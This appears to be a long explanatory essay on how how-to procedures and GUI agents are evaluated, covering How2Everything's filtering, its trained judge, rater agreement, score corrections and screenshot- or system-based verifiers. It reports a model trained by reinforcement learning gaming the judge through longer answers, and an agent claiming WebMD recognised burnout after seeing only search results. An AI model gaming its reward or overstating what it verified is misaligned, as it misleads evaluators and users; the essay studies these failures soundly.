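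Narrowing the goal this much can give away part of the answer. Under the rewriting prompt, a goal should describe the result and leave out the method, which is hard to do when the goal must also make only one method valid. The benchmark's goal for a Bolivian pork stew includes cooking the pork with spices, thickening the stew, and serving it with cooked potatoes and white corn, which is a fair outline of the nine reference steps.

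The rules also remove useful kinds of instruction. Real instructions often use "if" because the writer doesn't know the reader's starting state. "Open the fridge if it is closed" covers more cases than "open the fridge", but the rewriting rules replace conditions with a single branch. They can also remove warnings, which may be the most important lines in instructions for handling bleach or electrical wiring. How2Bench is therefore a weak test of whether a model qualifies its advice when it should.

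The resource list narrows the task further by revealing part of the starting state and hinting at the steps. For the sale of a share in a jointly owned apartment, the model receives a list containing a notary, a notarial document, a letter with a list of contents, and a receipt. These items suggest that the seller should have a notary prepare a document, send it to the co-owners and keep proof of delivery. The list doesn't indicate the 30-day wait for the co-owners to respond, because waiting requires no resources.

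The model must also write exactly as many steps as the reference contains, each a short sentence with one main action. The fixed count sets how finely the model divides the task and prevents it from gaining an advantage by writing more steps, but it can also force the model to merge or drop steps. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that people don't normally supply a resource list and a step count when they ask for advice, but they added both to make answers easier to compare.

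Across seven models, each additional required step lowered the odds of passing (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) by about 20%, after the researchers allowed for topic, number of resources and answer length. Each additional resource raised the odds by about 3%, which is consistent with the resource list acting as a mild hint. The five-step minimum therefore removes many of the easier tasks, and the 15-step maximum removes many of the harder ones.

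### What still got through

Chang and colleagues print one complete example from each of the 14 topics and a few more in their analysis of model errors. On a plain reading, several look like tasks that the filter should have removed. No study has audited these examples, though, and another reader might classify some of them differently. Chang and colleagues also chose them as illustrations, so the examples can't show how often the filter makes mistakes.

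The health example is a daily routine for preventing venous ulcers, which are leg sores caused by poor circulation. Its five steps are to wear compression stockings while awake, exercise regularly, apply lotion every day, check the legs for cuts and hard areas while applying the lotion, and put antiseptic ointment on any small sore. Someone has to find a sore before treating it, but the stockings, exercise and lotion can be done in any order, and the checking happens during the lotion step. The routine comes close to the filter's definition of a non-sequential process.

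The goal is also hard to check because success means that no ulcer develops. A person who follows the routine and stays healthy might never have developed one anyway. Even carrying out the routine would show very little unless researchers compared many people who followed it with many who didn't.

The apartment sale has a different weakness. The 30 days that co-owners get to decide whether to buy is a legal rule, but the goal doesn't name a country. The filter removes tasks that revolve around named entities because a reader needs outside context to judge them. This task also needs outside context, but that is harder to notice without a name. The filter might have been more likely to remove the task if the page had named the relevant law.

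In the published test of this item, the omission did little harm. Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5 both mentioned a statutory waiting or response period without giving its length, and the judge passed them. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from notifying the co-owners to completing the sale, and the judge failed it for skipping the wait. But the task's wording could still cause a false fail. If a model gave a correct procedure for a country where co-owners have no right to buy first, the judge would probably fail it, because the judge is instructed to rely on the goal and the reference and to use as little outside knowledge as possible.

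Other examples are closer to what the filters exclude. One task is to calculate a particle's path through a velocity field using Euler's method, a standard way to compute motion in small steps. It is nearly pure mathematics, and a short program could test it. A laboratory item includes the brand names PFU Ultra and Quantifluor, although both the filter and the final validation check for named entities. Its reference procedure has only four steps, below the minimum of five, because the step limit applies before rewriting, which can merge or delete steps.

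One of the three worked examples in the prompt that Chang and colleagues use to test models is a clearer case. It explains how to pair a digital pen with a tablet through the tablet's settings menus. The example isn't scored, so it doesn't affect what the benchmark covers, but it suggests that the researchers regard interface tasks like this one as ordinary how-to requests that are too hard to score.

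### Coverage against reliability

How-to advice makes up an estimated 8.5% of ChatGPT conversations, which makes it the fourth largest of 23 categories. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) gives an OpenAI figure of 28.8% of conversations worldwide for the broader category of practical guidance, and 14.7% for its own Australian sample. These figures don't show how many requests resemble the tasks that the filter removed. The 65% doesn't either, because it is a share of procedures on web pages, and people may ask chatbots about different things from those that websites explain.

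The choice of topics had already narrowed the range of tasks before the filter ran. None of the 14 topics is devoted to software or personal finance, although how-to questions about both are common. Chang and colleagues introduce their work with the examples of fixing a leaky tap, filing taxes and negotiating a raise. Fixing a tap suits the benchmark well, but the benchmark probably contains few tasks like the other two. Filing taxes usually involves a particular authority's forms or website and rules that change, and the right way to negotiate a raise depends on what the employer says.

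The benefit of removing these tasks is harder to measure. The researchers didn't have raters score a sample of them, so there is no direct evidence that agreement would have been lower. Even on tasks that passed the filter, the raters' alpha was only 0.593. The case for the filter rests mainly on the reasons given for removing each category. Those reasons are persuasive for interface tasks and creative work, where the text often lacks the information a judge needs, but less so for unordered lists, which a judge could score against a list of separate requirements.

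The narrower tasks still distinguish between models. On How2Bench, a fully trained model with 1 billion parameters passed about 6% of items and GPT-5 passed 68%. If filtering and rewriting had made the answers obvious, the weaker models would have done much better. For comparing models on ordered, mostly offline tasks with a clear goal, a benchmark that costs little to run seems worth the lost coverage.

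Results on How2Everything vary widely by topic, even among the tasks that remained. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, passed 60% of items on education and jobs but 26% of industrial ones. Given differences this large, there is no good reason to assume that a model would do equally well on software menus or travel plans, so the score is not a reliable measure of how-to advice in general.

The same selection affects training, because the procedures left over from the benchmark are used to train models. Some evidence suggests that skills learned on one kind of procedure carry over to others. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on all 14 topics, using the judge's verdicts as part of the reward, and its score rose by 10.1 percentage points. Training on science procedures alone raised the overall score by 9.4 points, and training on food procedures alone raised it by 5.6. Practice on the remaining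 tasks might therefore also improve advice on the removed ones. But the procedures in every topic had gone through the same filter and rewriting, so the experiment didn't test whether a model trained on single-route procedures gets better or worse at writing instructions that need conditional steps.

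## How2Everything: how far the judge can be trusted

Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, advertised How2Everything as a way to test whether a model's procedures "would actually work". In the paper, Chang and colleagues call the score a proxy and warn that it can't replace expert review or a real trial when safety is at stake. The evidence supports this weaker claim. The judge applies a written rule almost as consistently as trained raters do, and different judges rank models in nearly the same order, but a score of 68% doesn't mean that 68% of the procedures would work.

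### The scoring rule

How2Score is the scoring rule, and How2Judge is a small model trained to apply it. The judge receives the goal, the reference and the candidate procedure. It must list every critical failure in the candidate and link each one to the steps involved. The candidate passes only if the list is empty. A model's score is the share of its procedures that pass.

In full, a critical failure is an omission, an extra action, a contradiction, severe vagueness or any other departure from the reference that is serious enough to prevent the goal or make the instructions unusable. The judge's prompt sorts these faults into types and illustrates them:

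| Type of failure | What counts | Example from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | A step conflicts with the goal, or with the reference in a way that prevents the goal | Adding a drying agent before heating a chemical mixture, when the reference adds it at the end |
| Faulty structure | Steps conflict with each other, are incoherent or are too vague to follow | Cutting wood into five equal pieces, then arranging them from largest to smallest |
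| Missing action | An essential step from the reference has no equivalent | House-training a dog without praising it |
| Extra action | A step is unnecessary, confusing or harmful, or repeats an earlier one | Shampooing twice during a treatment for head lice |

The judge should accept differences in wording or detail, reordering that doesn't change the outcome, harmless extra steps, and omissions that another step implies. For example, a procedure can have someone meditate on a chair even if the reference has them sit cross-legged. Instructions for posting a parcel can leave out removing old labels, because the box may be new. Here the judge has to assume a convenient starting state, as raters may have done when they approved household plans that left out opening the fridge.

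Some of the prompt's examples fit the definition of a critical failure badly. A second shampoo is unlikely to stop a lice treatment from working, but the prompt counts it as a critical failure. In another example, the candidate includes a step for storing leftover fruit dip, which is also missing from the reference, and the prompt accepts this as a practical addition.

The judge has to decide what counts as a failure, and its verdicts aren't always consistent. One task was to copy a ring of DNA using PCR, in which a machine runs through set temperatures and times. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote that the machine should use "appropriate cycling conditions", and How2Judge passed the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro called for a program "optimized for whole plasmid amplification and nick repair", and How2Judge failed it as too vague. Neither answer gave a temperature or a time. GPT-5 declined to give the steps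 and also failed, so the score depends partly on whether a model refuses.

Because a single flagged item is enough to fail a procedure, the judge has more chances to fail a longer procedure by mistake. This could explain part of the fall in pass rates as the required number of steps rises.

### When the reference is wrong

The judge must rely on the goal and the reference and use as little outside knowledge as possible, so a small model can score procedures for tasks it has little knowledge of. But if the reference contains a mistake, the judge scores procedures against that mistake.

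Suppose the reference comes from a web page with a misprint that says to steep black tea for forty minutes instead of four. A judge that follows its instructions could fail a candidate that says four minutes and pass one that says forty. If the reference leaves out a necessary step, a candidate that also omits it passes, while one that includes it may fail because the judge treats the step as unnecessary.

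One of the prompt's examples may have this problem. Red lentils soak for eight hours in the reference and 30 minutes in the candidate. The prompt treats this difference as a critical failure, but red lentils soften quickly, and many cooks don't soak them at all.

GPT-4.1 approved 96.6% of the 7,000 references by reading them, without testing the procedures, and rejected about 240. In a similar check for *StepBench*, a majority of three human raters accepted 81.5% of a sample of 200 references, which GPT-4.1 had shortened and reordered from wikiHow articles. The two benchmarks have different sources and their reviewers answered different questions, so people might accept more or less than 81.5% of How2Everything's references.

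One experiment suggests that a model can't score well just by memorising the source. Chang and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model extra training on web pages that appeared up to ten times in the data, then tested it on procedures from those pages and from pages left out of the extra data. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, was 10.4 for the omitted pages and 1.4 for pages that appeared ten times, so the model had nearly memorised the repeated pages. It scored 14.0% on procedures from the omitted pages and 16.5% on procedures from pages that appeared ten times. The test isn't conclusive, because GPT-4.1 had rewritten the references, and a model that has memorised a page may not reproduce the rewritten version.

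### What the raters agreed on

To check the rule, the researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. In early pilots with 300 annotations, agreement between raters was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.273). Many raters flagged every difference from the reference as critical, or missed obvious failures in procedures that read smoothly.

The researchers then rewrote the training. Raters had to study five examples of critical failures and six of acceptable differences, and they couldn't submit an answer until 90 seconds had passed. The researchers also gave candidates a short test and chose the three who understood the rule best. With these three, alpha rose to the 0.593 given earlier.

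The increase shows that some people can learn to apply the rule fairly consistently, but it doesn't show that their labels became more accurate. The raters compared each candidate with a reference, as the judge does, so a wrong reference could mislead the raters and the judge in the same way. The researchers had also removed procedures that needed specialist knowledge. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well judges score harder legal, industrial or laboratory tasks, although the benchmark includes all three subjects.

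An alpha of 0.593 still leaves many disputed cases. The published percentages imply that the majority of raters found a critical failure in 98 procedures and none in the other 102. With the labels so evenly divided, two labels drawn at random would differ about half the time. The observed disagreement between pairs of raters was therefore about

$$D_o = (1-\alpha)D_e \approx 0.407 \times 0.5 \approx 0.20$$

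When three raters split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree. A pairwise disagreement of 0.20 therefore means the raters split on about 30% of the procedures, or roughly 60 of the 200. On each of those, the "correct" label would have changed if one rater in the majority had voted the other way.

Alpha was only 0.307 for the location of the first failure, probably in part because an omission has no line for raters to mark. Gemini's answer on the apartment sale notified the co-owners in step 2 and transferred the share in step 4, with no wait in between. Two raters who both noticed the missing wait could still mark different steps, one choosing step 2 because the wait should follow it and the other choosing step 4 because the transfer came too early.

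This counts against scoring such procedures step by step. A step-level judge needs consistent labels for training or testing, and the raters couldn't supply them even after they were trained. Training a model on these labels would penalise different steps depending partly on who had read the procedure. A stricter rule about which step to mark might help, but someone would have to decide where a missing step belongs.

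### How closely the judges matched the raters

Raters are also expensive. The study cost $3,600, or about $18 per procedure. At that rate, scoring one model on all 7,000 tasks would cost about $126,000, while GPT-5 can do it for around $15.

Chang and colleagues had five language models judge the 200 procedures that people had labelled. The models' verdicts matched the majority of raters on 76.5% to 83.0% of the procedures, with GPT-5 the highest. To build How2Judge, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 73,000 GPT-5 verdicts. They ran GPT-5 twice on each procedure and kept only those that got the same verdict both times, which probably removed many borderline cases from the training data.

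| Judge | Agreed with the majority | Faulty procedures failed | Good procedures passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.0% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| How2Judge | 80.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% |

For comparison, each rater agreed with the other raters between 84.7% and 88.5% of the time. These differences are small for a sample of 200. The 95% interval is about 78% to 88% for GPT-5 and about 75% to 86% for How2Judge. The two judges gave different verdicts on 19 procedures. GPT-5 matched the majority on 12 of these and How2Judge on seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

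The comparison with people may also be slightly unfair to the judges. A similar study for *StepBench*, whose judge uses almost the same rule, compared each rater with the other two only where those two agreed. The figures from Chang and colleagues are consistent with the same method. If they used it, the human range leaves out some of the most disputed procedures, while the judges' figures include all of them. The *StepBench* results were otherwise similar, with GPT-5 matching the majority on 85.5% of procedures.

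GPT-5 may therefore apply the rule about as well as a trained rater, at least on tasks that need no specialist knowledge. How2Judge is probably a little worse, but the sample is too small to be sure.

### Turning a score into a share of valid procedures

How2Judge passed 67.99% of the procedures GPT-5 wrote. It probably passed some bad procedures and failed some good ones. If its error rates are known, a formula can correct the pass rate for both kinds of mistake.

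Let $\theta$ be the true share of good procedures and $p$ the share that the judge passes. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a good procedure passes, and $q_0$ the chance that a faulty one fails. The procedures that pass are then a mixture of correct passes and false passes:

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have long used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation.

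The rater study gives $q_1 = 0.814$ and $q_0 = 0.796$ for How2Judge. For GPT-5's procedures, the formula gives

$$\theta = \frac{0.6799 + 0.796 - 1}{0.796 + 0.814 - 1} = \frac{0.4759}{0.610} \approx 0.78$$

If 780 of 1,000 procedures are good, the judge passes about 635 of them and rejects about 145. It also passes about 45 of the 220 faulty ones, so about 680 pass in total. The corrected figure is ten points higher than the original because the judge wrongly rejects more procedures than it wrongly passes.

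The 78% has a 95% interval of about 68% to 88% from small samples alone, because the error rates behind it come from only 98 faulty and 102 good procedures. "Good" here means that most of the raters would find no critical failure, so a good procedure may still not work.

A bigger problem appears when the same error rates are applied to a weak model. At the end of its main training stage, a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 scored 1.59%. The formula then gives

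$$\theta = \frac{0.0159 + 0.796 - 1}{0.610} \approx -0.31$$

If How2Judge wrongly passed 20.4% of faulty procedures from every model, even a model that never wrote a good one would score about 20%. The small model scored only 1.59%, so the judge must have wrongly passed a much smaller share of its faulty procedures. If nearly all of that model's procedures were faulty, the share was below 2%.

The likely explanation is that weak models make more obvious mistakes. About 12% of this model's answers had the wrong number of steps, and about 6% repeated a step word for word. GPT-5's faults are probably subtler, such as a wrong time or a missing condition, and the judge may miss more of them. If the false-pass rate on GPT-5's procedures were 40% instead of 20.4%, with $q_1$ unchanged, the corrected share would be about 68% instead of 78%. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found a similar pattern in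 recorded runs.

Differences like this can also distort comparisons between models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied judges marking answers to exam-style questions with known correct answers. Judge accuracy, measured by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than guessing. It varied widely depending on which model wrote the answers. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.528 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.181 on answers from Gemma 3. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better.

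Applying one set of error rates to every model can't correct a wrong ranking, because the formula divides every difference between scores by the same number. For How2Judge that number is 0.610, which makes the gaps about 64% wider. If the judge is more lenient with one model, the correction can make a misleading gap look larger. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model and checking that they are similar before using one set for all of them. For How2Bench, people would need to label a new sample of procedures from each model.

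### Longer answers score higher

Early in the project, Chang and colleagues found that rewriting a procedure in more words could raise its score even when they tried not to add information. This is one reason they limited models to short, single-action steps, but some of the effect remained. Among procedures on similar topics with the same number of steps and resources, an answer 10% longer relative to the reference had about 16% higher odds of passing.

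The effect was much larger when the researchers used the judge to train a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded Qwen3-8B for procedures that How2Judge passed and for correctly numbered steps. In the main run, they also rewarded it for staying close to the reference's length, with full marks for answers within 20% of that length.

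The model scored 38.52% before training and 48.62% after training with the length reward, with answers about as long as the references. In an earlier run without the length reward, it scored 67.00%, almost level with GPT-5, but its answers were 1.53 times as long as the references. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, showed the same pattern, scoring 43.52% with length control and 54.41% without it.

The researchers describe the extra gains as consistent with "length gaming", meaning that the model learned to write more because the judge gives longer text higher scores. That is probably part of the explanation, since padding alone could raise scores in the earlier test. But some of the added text may have been useful. In one example, a model's recipe for glazed nuts failed because it didn't give the cooking times or say when to cover the pot. Adding those details would make the recipe longer and easier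 to follow. Missing times, quantities and temperatures were among the common faults in model answers, and a strict length limit leaves less room for such details.

Extra details can also be wrong. The judge can detect a cooking time that contradicts the reference, but if the reference gives no time, the judge has little basis for rejecting an invented one and may score the answer higher for seeming more precise.

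The published results don't show how much of the 18-point difference came from padding. Chang and colleagues had other judges rescore the length-controlled answers but don't report doing the same for the longer ones, and no raters compared the two sets. Controlling length was still a sensible precaution, though it may have made some instructions less useful.

### Different judges, similar rankings

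The choice of judge changes the scores considerably. The researchers had How2Judge, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the same procedures from three models, before and after length-controlled training:

| Model | How2Judge | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 48.62% | 41.39% | 28.13% |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | 43.52% | 36.28% | 24.83% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 38.52% | 32.63% | 20.10% |
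| OLMo 3 7B, after training | 37.89% | 31.71% | 20.30% |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 30.29% | 27.13% | 15.66% |
| OLMo 3 7B, before training | 27.30% | 20.63% | 13.53% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B passed 39% of the tasks according to How2Judge and 20% according to Gemini, so estimates of how often the model gives usable instructions depend heavily on the judge. The ranking of the six model versions hardly changes, however. How2Judge and GPT-5 rank them identically, and Gemini swaps only the third and fourth, which are less than one percentage point apart under every judge.

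Training also raised Qwen3-8B's score under all three judges, by 10.1 points with How2Judge, 8.8 with GPT-5 and 8.0 with Gemini. The smaller gains with GPT-5 and Gemini suggest that the model may have learned a few habits that suit How2Judge in particular, but most of the improvement remained. Gemini's result is more persuasive than GPT-5's, which is not a fully independent check because How2Judge was trained on GPT-5's verdicts.

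The researchers ran a similar check on models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, using How2Judge and a judge from each family. All four judges ranked the models in the same order, so there was no sign that a judge's bias toward its own family had changed the ranking.

Agreement between judges is good evidence that the rankings don't depend on one judge's quirks. It is weaker evidence that the rankings are right, because all the judges used the same rule and references. They can agree on a wrong order if they all favour longer answers or miss the same subtle faults. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) warn that benchmarks scored by language models can produce confident rankings that are mostly noise when their aims are loose and nobody can verify the results. How2Score has a more specific aim than judging general quality, but its verdicts are just as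 hard to verify. Its ranking is probably reliable when models are far apart, as with OLMo 2 at 6% and GPT-5 at 68%, but a gap of a few points could arise because the judge treats each model's mistakes differently.

### Testing a judge with small edits

Researchers can learn more about a judge by changing one thing in a text and checking whether the verdict changes when it should. This needs no trial of the procedure, only an original that works and edits whose effect is clear. The tea procedure from earlier gives some examples:

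| Edit | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|
| Change "Boil a kettle of water" to "Bring a kettle of water to the boil" | No |
| Put the leaves in the pot before boiling the kettle | No |
| Delete the step that adds the leaves | Yes, from pass to fail |
| Change the wait from four minutes to forty | Only if very bitter tea counts as a failure |

A judge has to do well on both kinds of edit. A judge that passes every procedure will never change its verdict after a harmless edit, but it will also miss the deleted tea leaves.

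*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of test on seven language-model judges, which had to decide whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Some edits were harmless changes to formatting, tone or word order. Others made a claim too broad or too certain, for example by extending it to a wider population or removing the conditions under which researchers had observed an effect. Three people labelled every edit without knowing its intended purpose, so the correct answers didn't come from another model.

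How2Everything asked each judge for a graded score and set a cut-off at which it kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56.1% of these edits, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, detected 9.3%. The removal of a cautious word such as "may" was especially hard to detect, and the judges detected it only 21% of the time.

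These numbers don't apply directly to How2Judge, because judging a scientific claim is a different task from judging a procedure, and several of the seven judges were small or inexpensive models. How2Judge also has a reference to compare with, which should make a deleted step easier to spot. But the results show that a judge can be very consistent and still miss most changes in meaning, so consistency is weak evidence that a judge notices faults.

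Chang and colleagues don't report this kind of test for How2Judge. It would be fairly easy to run, especially for the faults that matter most in strong models' answers, such as a changed temperature or a missing waiting period. If the judge detected deleted steps but missed wrong numbers, its high scores for strong models would be harder to trust.

The same test could help separate useful detail from padding, but people would first have to agree on which added words change the meaning. Chen and colleagues tried adding short descriptions that were supposed to leave a claim unchanged. In one batch of 46 additions, one rater thought 32 changed the claim, while the other two raters almost never thought so. Agreement was so low that they dropped this type of edit from the test.

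## Software tasks: the judge cannot see the screen

One of the tasks in *StepBench* is to blur the background of a Zoom video call in the mobile app. Chang and colleagues excluded interface tasks like this from How2Everything. The reference has five steps:

1. Open Zoom on the phone.
2. Join a meeting.
3. Tap the button with three dots to open a menu.
4. Choose "Virtual Background" or "Background and Filters".
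5. Tap "Blur".

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, wrote a procedure that follows the same route as far as the Virtual Background menu, but then has the user choose an available background or upload one. The judge failed the procedure for replacing the background and omitting the essential step of selecting Blur.

Any careful reader could notice that omission, but how much it matters depends on where the app puts Blur. In the reference, Blur is an option on the page that step 4 opens. If the app shows it alongside the available backgrounds, a user who wants a blur will probably tap it, and the instructions will work. If Blur is on a separate tab, the user may choose a background image instead. The judge has to guess because neither text describes the layout.

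Step 4 of the reference gives two names for one menu item, probably because the name varies between versions of the app. The steps don't indicate which version has which name, or whether every account has the option.

Some software tasks are easier to judge. Another *StepBench* reference uses the command `uptime -p` to check how long a Linux computer has been running. A model left out `-p`, and the judge passed its answer because the omission changes only the format of the output. A reader who knows the command can tell this without seeing the terminal.

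### The same instructions on two phones

Suppose Ana and Ben both follow the Zoom reference exactly. Ana has a personal account, and her version of the app has "Background and Filters" in the menu. Ben uses his employer's account, and an administrator has switched off background effects, so the item is missing from his menu.

| Step | Ana's phone | Ben's phone |
|---|---|---|
| Open the Zoom app | Works | Works |
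| Join a meeting | Works | Works |
| Tap the three-dot menu | Menu opens | Menu opens |
| Tap the background item | Effects page opens | No such item |
| Tap "Blur" | Background blurs | Ben never gets this far |

In the notation from the fridge example, $s_3$ is the state just before step 4. Ana's phone meets every precondition of that step. For Ben's phone,

$$\text{pre}(\text{tap background item}) \setminus s_3 = \{\text{background item in menu}\}$$

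The phones differed before either person began, although the first three steps work the same on both. A validator could predict Ben's failure if someone had written his account settings into $s_0$. The judge has only the five steps, which are the same for both people, so its single verdict will be wrong for one of them.

Ben's problem is also harder to fix. A cook who finds the fridge closed can add a step to open it, but Ben can't restore a setting that only an administrator controls.

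What is already open also matters. If Ana is in a meeting when she looks up the instructions, she will skip the first two steps without thinking, but a program that follows the instructions literally may search for a "Join" button that isn't on the screen.

A judge that passes the reference is in effect estimating that most users' phones are like Ana's. The estimate may be good, but the judge has to base it on knowledge of Zoom and its users, because the steps contain no information about either.

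### Comparing each action with one recorded path

Researchers can show agents the screen, but testing them in live apps is difficult because the apps change and some tasks involve real payments or private accounts. One alternative is offline step matching, in which a person performs a task once while software records the screen and the action at each step. The evaluator later shows a model each recorded screen, asks for the next action, and compares the model's answer with what the person did.

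Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, built a toolkit for these tests and recorded 16,080 tasks in 674 Chinese Android apps. They write a recording as

$$\tau = ((a_0, o_0), (a_1, o_1), \dots, (a_T, o_T))$$

where $o_i$ is a screenshot and $a_i$ is the person's action. At step $i$, the model receives the current screenshot and a history of the earlier recorded steps, and predicts an action $\hat{a}_i$. In the researchers' training experiments, a tap matched if it landed inside a box that annotators had drawn around the right button, while typed text had to be identical.

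This method can fail a model for taking a different valid route. Suppose Zoom also lets users turn on blur from a settings page before they join a meeting, but the person who made the recording joined first. A model that opens the settings page is marked wrong on step 2. The next screenshot shows the inside of a meeting, so the model can't finish the route it chose.

For the same reason, offline matching can't test recovery from a wrong tap. If the model opens the wrong menu at step 3, step 4 still begins from the correct one, so the model is never shown the result of its mistake and never has to press "back". Qu and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring method assumes the model stays on the recorded path.

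Qu and colleagues also tried a partial remedy. Whenever the model's action matches the recording, the history for later steps keeps the model's own reasoning instead of a reconstruction. Across six models, step scores from this version tracked success on live Android tasks more closely than ordinary offline scores did. Six models is a small sample, and the remedy still returns the model to the recorded path after every mistake. They don't recommend it as a substitute for live tests.

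Agents working in live apps often make mistakes and recover from them. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had eleven models attempt 169 tasks on physical Android phones, once with a short goal and once with detailed steps. Of the 1,294 runs that succeeded, 663 (51%) contained a wrong turn or a repeated loop.

Success and recovery don't always go together, either. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, 64%, but got back to a valid route after only 56% of its wrong turns when it had detailed steps. GUI-Owl-1.5 succeeded in only 17% of those runs but got back after 82% of its wrong turns. GPT-5.6 Sol made far fewer wrong turns, so those may have been harder to undo. An evaluator who used only offline matching would not see these differences.

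### Merging several runs into a graph

One way to accept more routes is to record several people and combine their runs. *ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with smartphone requests from 28 people in China aged 59 to 84. Some requests are indirect, such as "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it." The researchers collected 249 requests and ran agents on 130 of them in live apps. The other 119 involved apps for things like payment, ride-hailing and shopping, where live runs would have raised privacy problems or given unstable results.

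For those 119, annotators completed each task on real phones and recorded several valid runs. Software then compared the text and components of the recorded screens to find those that showed the same state. Each distinct state became a point in a graph, and each recorded action became an arrow between points. An agent succeeds if its actions follow the arrows to the final screen and it declares that it is done. Taps can be up to 50 pixels off, and typed text needs to match only approximately.

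A graph can accept routes that nobody recorded. Suppose one annotator reaches a shop's basket page by searching and pays by card, while another reaches it by browsing and pays from a phone balance. Once the two basket pages are merged into a single point, the graph accepts all four combinations of route and payment. This is useful if the pages are the same state. But if the first annotator applied a voucher that the basket page doesn't display, the pages look identical and lead to different totals, a difference that merging screens by appearance can't detect.

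An agent that takes a valid route outside the graph still fails. This may partly explain why Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 76% of the live tasks but only 16% of the graph tasks. Zhan and colleagues suggest that live agents also benefit from seeing the result of a mistake and trying another way. But the two sets contain different tasks in different apps, so the gap doesn't measure how often the graphs reject valid routes.

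Zhang and colleagues built larger graphs by having an agent explore ten apps in advance, then reviewing the results by hand. The graphs contain 2,909 screens and 3,116 transitions, about one recorded action per screen, though most app screens offer many more. A step counts as a wrong turn if it leaves the part of the graph for its task, so some of the wrong turns in those 663 successful runs may have been valid routes that the exploration missed.

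### Reading a run that somebody has already carried out

Other researchers let the agent finish and then judge the recorded run. The agent has already carried out the steps, which nobody had done with the Zoom instructions, and the screenshots show at least part of what happened.

*EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, November 2026) had agents answer 220 requests on live English and Korean websites. For each request, people listed what an agent would have to see on the site to justify its answer. For example, if someone asks for compact furniture for occasional guests, the agent needs evidence that an item fits a small room and that a guest can sleep on it. Two annotators independently wrote these lists for 50 requests and agreed on 48.

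The judge works only from screenshots taken during the run, because the website may have changed since then. It goes through three stages:

1. It writes down the text and relevant visual details from the screenshots.
2. It links the agent's claims and the list of required evidence to these notes.
3. It decides whether the notes support each claim and requirement.

With the notes extracted in the first stage, the judge agreed with people on 89% to 97% of runs, depending on their length. When the same model judged the same runs directly from the images, it agreed on only 58% to 72%. Both versions started from the same screenshots, so extraction helped the judge find and use information that was already there. Extraction can also lose information. In one run, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the notes left out the relevant visual detail, so the later stages couldn't confirm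 the answer.

Google's Gemini agent appeared to complete 83% of the tasks, but a careful reading of the screens showed that it had seen the required evidence and kept its claims within that evidence in only 49%. The other answers weren't necessarily false, since an agent can give a correct answer without checking it. One agent reported that the health website WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition, but the only page it had reached was a list of search results with titles such as "Diabetes Burnout" and "Parental Burnout".

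### Looking at the machine afterwards

Some effects never appear in a screenshot. For example, an app may show a note that the agent typed but failed to save. A judge can't find this out by reading the images more carefully, but someone with access to the computer can open the file to check.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a verifier that explores the app and the machine after an agent stops, then turns the request into a list of requirements. It checks each one by looking at the screen or by reading files, databases and settings. The agent's report that it has finished doesn't count as evidence. The run passes if every essential requirement is met and fails if any is clearly unmet. Otherwise the verifier gives no verdict.

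The researchers compared it with a judge that used the same language model but only read the recorded run. They counted runs without a verdict as failures.

| Test environment | Judge: accuracy | Judge: false passes | VeriCUA: accuracy | VeriCUA: false passes | VeriCUA: no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps | 78.4% | 15.4% | 90.5% | 7.7% | 18% |
| Desktop programs | 73.4% | 27.9% | 79.5% | 13.9% | 22% |
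| Scientific software | 71.6% | 24.8% | 86.4% | 5.4% | 30% |

Part of the fall in false passes comes from caution, because a run without a verdict can't be a false pass. On desktop programs, VeriCUA accepted 71% of the successful runs, while the judge accepted 75%. But caution alone wouldn't have raised accuracy in all three environments. In a separate test on Android, the researchers first limited the verifier to the screen, then let it read stored data as well. With that access, it reached more verdicts without more false passes, and every correct verdict the access added relied on a file or an app's stored data.

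*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit with another verifier, which looks at the recorded screenshots first and interacts with the computer only if they are inconclusive. On desktop runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the verifier's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 78.5% without any tools for interacting with the computer.

This kind of access is easy to provide on a test machine. Sun and colleagues had full control of a simulated Android phone and saved a copy of its state after each run. But an evaluator can't read the database of somebody else's shopping website. Even with access, a verifier that changes settings while inspecting the system can destroy the evidence.

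### Text that a judge mistakes for action

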